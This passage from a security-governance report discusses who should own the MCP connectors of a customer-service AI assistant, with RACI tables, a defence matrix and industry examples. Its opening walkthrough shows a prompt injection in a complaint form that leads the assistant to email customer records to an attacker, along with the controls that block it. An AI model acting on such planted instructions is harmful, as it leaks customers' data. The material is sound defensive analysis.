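4. If the database can't issue such a narrow token, the records reach the model, which tries to email them to an outside address. The gateway refuses because the address isn't in the customer's file.
5. If the attacker used their own address in the complaint form, it is in the file and the gateway allows the email. Only the employee, who has to approve the message, can now notice the extra records at the bottom.

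The token's narrow permissions are the most valuable control in this case, because the later controls depend on a rule the attacker can satisfy or on an employee paying attention. Different controls stop other failures.

| Failure | Where it stops | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The document converter tries to read the database key | When it opens the settings file, which no longer contains a key | The converter misuses access the company has given it |
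| An update to a local connector copies emails to its author | Before installation, because the company has pinned the old version | The reviewer misses the harmful line and approves the update |
| An attacker sends the employee a forged sign-in link | At the connector's sign-in server, if it accepts only the company's identity provider | The connector still allows ordinary sign-in |
| A project's settings file starts a harmful command | At the approved list or, failing that, inside the sandbox | The sandbox gives the command too much access |
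| An intruder steals the mailbox token from the outside operator | Only when someone revokes the token | The intruder has already copied the mailbox |
| A customer falsely claims that the company agreed to a larger refund | At approval, if the employee sees the order record | The employee approves without comparing the amounts |

### The control that companies choose least

Someone has to decide what the assistant may do in order to issue the narrow token, and companies seem reluctant to do this. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by the security company Illumio, reported by Help Net Security, most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they named their two main controls for AI, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common answer. Instructions and constraints built into the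 AI, outside containment, and human oversight were among the most common.

Illumio sells containment products, so it benefits if companies worry about agents with too much access. Each respondent could name only two controls, so the low ranking doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies set no limits. Still, the order is surprising, because built-in instructions work only if the model follows them.

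Companies may also overestimate how much they can check afterwards. In the same survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Even that 49% may be too high, because in Gravitee's survey only one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier, although some of the others may delete their logs sooner than that.

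Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says companies put off restricting a new agent because it is hard to define in advance what the agent should do, and nobody wants to break something useful. They plan to restrict it later but rarely do. He suggests starting with the agent that can reach the most sensitive data, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and blocking everything else. For the customer-service assistant, the list could be as short as reading the open customer's complaints and drafting a reply to the address on file.

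## How can ownership be assigned so that it works?

The customer-service company could assign its connectors to the security team, the team that runs the assistant, the developers who build or install them, or the manager whose staff use them. Each has some of the authority and knowledge the job needs, but none has all of it. The company could also give each control a separate owner.

### Five proposals

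Central security teams often become the owner by default. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that this happens when a company names nobody else, and that it is a mistake to make security teams the default owner of business decisions. The main argument for central ownership is that one team can apply the same rules everywhere and has no product deadline to meet. That team needs the power to block any connector and enough staff to review them all. AWS, which requires a security review before every launch, found that its product teams always grew faster than its security teams, so the reviews became a bottleneck. A security team also can't easily tell whether customer-service staff need permission to send mail or could manage with permission to create drafts.

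Port, which sells software to platform teams, argues that security teams can build the list of approved connectors, but platform teams should keep it current and limit each connector to what is safe and useful. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes how, without a common route, teams in large companies built dozens of MCP servers and each chose its own sign-in method. Some servers had none because they were "internal only", and others used one key for every caller. To find out who had used a tool on a particular day, someone had to match up logs from a dozen systems.

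A platform team can prevent this only for connectors that use its route. Developers can still bypass that route by editing a settings file, and employees can do so by approving a consent page, unless the company blocks both. The platform team may also know how a connector runs without knowing how sensitive its data is. AWS's *Governing AI Assets at Scale with MCP Gateway and Registry* describes a compromise in which central IT keeps the approved list and each line of business publishes its own connectors.

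AWS argues for making developers the owners. Its own product teams are accountable for the security of what they build, although a central team checks the work before launch. AWS's *Distribute security ownership* recommends a similar split to customers, and *Define ownership of security findings* states the underlying rule that the team that can configure a resource is responsible for configuring it securely. A central cloud team remains responsible for settings that affect everyone. Developers know the code and can repair it, but the rule assumes that they work for the company, and the database connector's author doesn't. The in-house developer who installed the connector could become its owner, but would need permission to cancel a key that a whole department uses.

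Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved the use should own the outcome, while the chief information security officer owns the limits: what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly someone can stop it. In the example, the head of customer service would answer for leaked complaints. The department that benefits would then also bear the risk, which should give it more reason to be careful. But the head of customer service may not know that an outside firm holds the mailbox tokens, and after a leak the two owners could argue about whether the use or the limits were at fault. Nandakumara also says the vendor "is never the answer", which is too strong, since a vendor that breaks its own GDPR duties may have to pay for the damage.

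Microsoft has built a similar split into Entra Agent ID, its product for managing agents' accounts. Every agent identity must have a sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. A technical owner, who manages settings and credentials, is optional. If a user creates an agent identity through an application without naming a sponsor, Microsoft normally makes that user the sponsor, so the sponsor's name may only show who created the identity. Sponsors can disable an agent but can't re-enable it, according to Entradiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. This seems sensible, because a manager can stop an agent quickly, but someone with technical knowledge has to decide whether to restart it.

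Finally, SC Media proposes dividing ownership by control. It lists five points where a company can constrain an AI system: the tools and credentials it may use, the input it accepts, the output it passes on, the approval of each use, and checks that content is authentic. Four specialist teams share these points, with application security taking both input and output. As with separately owned connectors, nobody may own the combination. For example, one team might permit "create draft" while another checks drafts only for offensive language. Zeltser also recommends assigning owners to separate activities, and warns that "everyone's responsibility" can easily become nobody's.

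The proposals concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The head of customer service is best placed to judge whether the assistant is worth the risk, and the security team is best placed to set limits. The platform team can run the approved route. Each connector still needs one named person who makes sure all of this happens and is able to stop the connector.

### A table of who does, approves and answers

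The usual way to divide work like this is a RACI table, which the Cloud Security Alliance recommends for AI governance. The letters stand for responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted and informed. The Information Security Forum's *Lead the way in responsible AI adoption* adds a fifth role, supportive, for people who help. The most useful rule, from the AI project guide *RACI Matrix*, is that several people can do a task but exactly one answers for it.

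The standard letters don't separate approving a task from being accountable for it, so the table below has a column for each. Suppose the company makes the head of its platform team the owner of both connectors, with authority to have any of the connectors' credentials cancelled at any hour.

| Task | Does the work | Approves | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which records and actions the assistant needs | Customer-service team leaders | Head of security | Head of customer service |
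| Check the connector's code, or the firm that runs it | Security reviewer, with the legal team for the contract | Head of security | Head of platform |
| Issue the database key | Database administrator | Head of platform; also head of security if the key can do more than read | Head of platform |
| Connect staff mailboxes | Mail administrator | Head of security | Head of platform |
| Keep a list of all keys and tokens | Platform engineer | Nobody | Head of platform |
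| Install an update | Platform engineer | Security reviewer | Head of platform |
| Watch for unusual tool calls | Security analyst | Nobody | Head of security |
| Switch off a connector in an emergency | Platform or security engineer on call | Nobody | Head of platform |
| Cancel the database key | Database administrator on call | Nobody, once platform or security asks | Head of platform |
| Revoke the mailbox tokens | Mail administrator on call | Nobody, once platform or security asks | Head of platform |
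| Notify the data protection regulator | Legal team | Head of legal | Head of legal |
| Tell affected customers | Customer-service staff | Head of legal | Head of customer service |
| Retire the connector | Platform engineer, with database and mail administrators | Head of customer service | Head of platform |

The emergency tasks have no approver because waiting for one would give a thief more time. An engineer may then switch off a connector over a false alarm, but an hour without the assistant usually does less harm than an hour of theft. The data protection officer should be consulted about the first task and both notifications, but is not accountable for any of them because the role has to stay independent.

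The last column leaves out the outside programmer and the email connector's operator because the company can't give them orders. It has to put what it needs from the operator in a contract, including whom to warn about a break-in and when to delete the mailbox tokens. *Who's responsible when AI goes wrong*, a framework from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, covers some of the other outside parties. Under it, model providers are responsible for a model's known susceptibility to prompt injection and for handling reports of weaknesses in the model. That helps a customer decide whom to ask, but the company still has to limit what a successful injection can do.

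An organisation can fill in the table and still not follow it. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* covers a report by the security company Check Point, in which 45% of organisations had documented AI security policies but only 14% actively enforced and audited them. When asked who was primarily accountable for AI security risk, 44% named the security chief or team, 40% a committee drawn from several departments, and 36% the chief information officer or IT leadership. These total 120%, so some respondents must have named more than one. A committee is also a poor choice for the last column of the table, because it can't act quickly when a key has to be cancelled outside working hours.

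### The AI Defense Matrix

Zeltser and Yu's grid in *The AI Defense Matrix* starts from types of asset instead of a list of tasks. Its rows are the eight asset classes, and its columns are the six functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern (set policy and responsibilities), identify (find out what exists), protect, detect, respond and recover. Each of the 48 cells contains a kind of activity or tool. For example, the cell where agent identities meet "respond" covers revoking credentials, quarantining agents and ending sessions.

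A company first marks each cell as covered, partly covered or absent, starting with the "govern" column. Zeltser then advises choosing the most relevant cells and giving each one an owner, so the company doesn't have to fill all 48. The table below applies this to the three classes that cover most of the connector layer. Its rows and columns are swapped to fit, and the activities are adapted to the example.

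| Function | Tools on staff computers | AI traffic | Agent identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Decide which connectors staff may use: security | Decide which outside services may receive data: security | Set limits on keys and tokens: security |
| Identify | List the connectors on every computer: platform | Find calls that bypass the gateway: security | List every key and token: identity team |
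| Protect | Enforce the approved list: platform | Block unapproved recipients: platform | Issue narrow, short-lived tokens: identity team |
| Detect | Test the assistant with planted instructions: security | Notice unusual calls: security | Notice a token in use from a strange address: security |
| Respond | Disable a connector: platform | Block a destination: platform | Cancel a credential: identity team |
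| Recover | Restore the last approved settings: platform | Switch to a backup gateway: platform | Issue new credentials: identity team |

The complaints themselves belong to a fourth class, runtime AI data, which includes everything the model reads while it works. That class's "protect" cell contains defences against prompt injection.

The matrix can help the company find work that nobody does before an attacker finds the gap. For example, the company may have no name to put next to "list every key and token". But each cell covers a type of asset, not an individual connector, so the identity team can own the procedure for cancelling credentials without knowing that the database key has leaked. The head of platform, who owns the connector, still has to make sure someone cancels that key. The company therefore needs both tables.

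It is also unclear where a connector belongs in the matrix. None of Zeltser's current row descriptions mentions the MCP server program itself, though an earlier draft had a row that named MCP servers, according to Zeltser and Yu's change log. A company using the matrix should therefore decide explicitly who looks after the connector's own code. The company also cannot buy a product for every cell. Zeltser counted 239 products in the matrix's catalogue and found that some cells had none, which leaves those activities to staff and general-purpose tools.

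### Companies that run many connectors

Microsoft has published the most detailed account of named ownership. Inside the company, every MCP server has an owner, a contract (a statement of what the server may do) and an approval record. The owner must declare the server's tools, the data it touches, how callers sign in, where it runs and who is on call. Microsoft publishes a server in its internal catalogue only after security, privacy and responsible AI reviews. Microsoft reviews the server again if its self-description changes. Staff can cut off a server at the assistant or at the gateway, and they practise doing so.

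Microsoft was still "working toward" complete logging of tool calls and automatic detection of unknown servers. It reports faster reviews, fewer unregistered servers and quicker resolution of incidents, but gives no figures. It also sells several of the products it describes.

Cloudflare's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026) describes a platform team in charge of the approved way to build connectors. Cloudflare decided early that connectors on employees' computers were a security liability, because each person chose what to install and when to update it. Now an employee who wants to build a connector first gets approval from an AI governance team, then copies a template and writes the tool definitions. The template blocks changes to data by default, logs activity and manages secrets. Cloudflare also scans its network for remote connectors that bypass this process. The article doesn't mention a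 named owner for each connector. Its main measurement concerns cost: a new way of presenting tools to the model cut the text of their definitions by 94%.

*How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes how Uber divides the work differently. A central gateway uses a language model to turn descriptions of more than 10,000 internal services into tool definitions. Each service's owner decides which tools to expose and can correct the wording. Every change goes through a security scan, and outside connectors face stricter checks than internal ones. This keeps decisions with people who know the service, though they may accept the generated definitions without much thought. Uber's published figures cover usage, such as more than 1,500 active agents a month, but not security incidents.

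A central route doesn't necessarily need a large team. Roughly one and a half engineers built the gateway at the AI company Sierra, sometimes as a background task, according to persistent.info's *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary* (2026). The job was still bigger than it looked, and a drawing in the diary shows the gateway as an iceberg with four items above the water and 40 below. One team there claims ownership of an area by "grabbing the lock", which tells colleagues to check with the claimant before changing anything in it. This is quick and probably works well among people who talk every day. It would work less well for the mailbox tokens in the example, because the outside operator has no reason to know or care who grabbed the lock.

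### What the comparisons can show

No published study compares breach rates between these ways of assigning connector ownership. The closest evidence is about universities. In *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020) examined 504 American institutions over four years and found fewer breaches at those with centralised IT governance. The association was stronger where the computing environment was more mixed, meaning it had a wider assortment of platforms, applications and vendors (Maryland Smith, 2020).

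A company with dozens of connectors from different authors has that kind of environment, so the result somewhat supports deciding centrally which connectors to allow and how they sign in. It doesn't show that a central security team should do all the work. The study is also older than MCP, and universities that centralise IT may differ from others in ways that affect breaches.

AWS trains volunteers in its product teams, called Security Guardians, to raise security questions early and check their team's work before the central review. It reports 22.5% fewer medium and high severity findings in those reviews and 26.9% less time per review. The findings are problems caught before launch, not breaches, and AWS doesn't explain how it made the comparison. Teams with a volunteer who cares about security might well have done better even without the training. The programme kept the central review,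 so the figures support adding security knowledge to product teams, not leaving them to handle security alone.

In Fastly's survey, 62% of respondents said that shared responsibility improves response times, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These are opinions, but a company can measure its own response times.

### Tests of real ownership

A connector's owner should first provide a list of its credentials, including who holds each one and who can cancel it. Someone else should then compare the list with the records at the database and mail providers. If the mail provider shows 60 active permissions for the email connector and the owner's list has 45, the owner wouldn't think to protect the other 15 mailboxes.

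A timed drill tests whether the owner can act. One evening, without warning, a tester asks the person on call to shut off the database connector within an hour. The clock should stop when the database rejects the old key, not when the connector disappears from the assistant, because a thief with a copy of the key doesn't need the connector. The email connector needs the same drill, which ends when the mail provider rejects the operator's tokens. If every computer shares one database key, the company may refuse to risk the drill because shutting off the key would cut off all of them. The same would happen after a real theft, so the company should replace the shared key first.

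Ownership should also hold up when people leave. If the open-source programmer abandons the database connector, the owner should be able to repair it, replace it or switch it off. The company can test this by asking its own staff to fix a small bug without the programmer's help. The owner may leave too. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* says that when an agent's sponsor leaves, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager. This keeps a name on the record, but Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says the transfer happens silently unless the company has set up certain workflows, such as those Microsoft offers to email the manager and any co-sponsors. To check the handover, the company can ask the new sponsor what the agent does and which connectors it uses.

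An owner also has to be able to refuse. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term "responsibility anchor" for a person or official role with formal authority to accept or reject the risk that remains after precautions. An AI agent can carry out tasks within set limits, but under this definition it can't be the anchor. The company could look for a case where the head of platform rejected or delayed a connector that another department wanted, and check whether the decision held. If no such case exists, every request may have been safe, or the owner may have been unable to refuse.

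In the last test, the company asks the email connector's operator whom it would contact about a break-in, then sends a practice warning to that address on a weekend. If the warning goes to the employee who first clicked "approve", the head of platform won't hear about a stolen token in time to revoke it, even if the rest of the table works.
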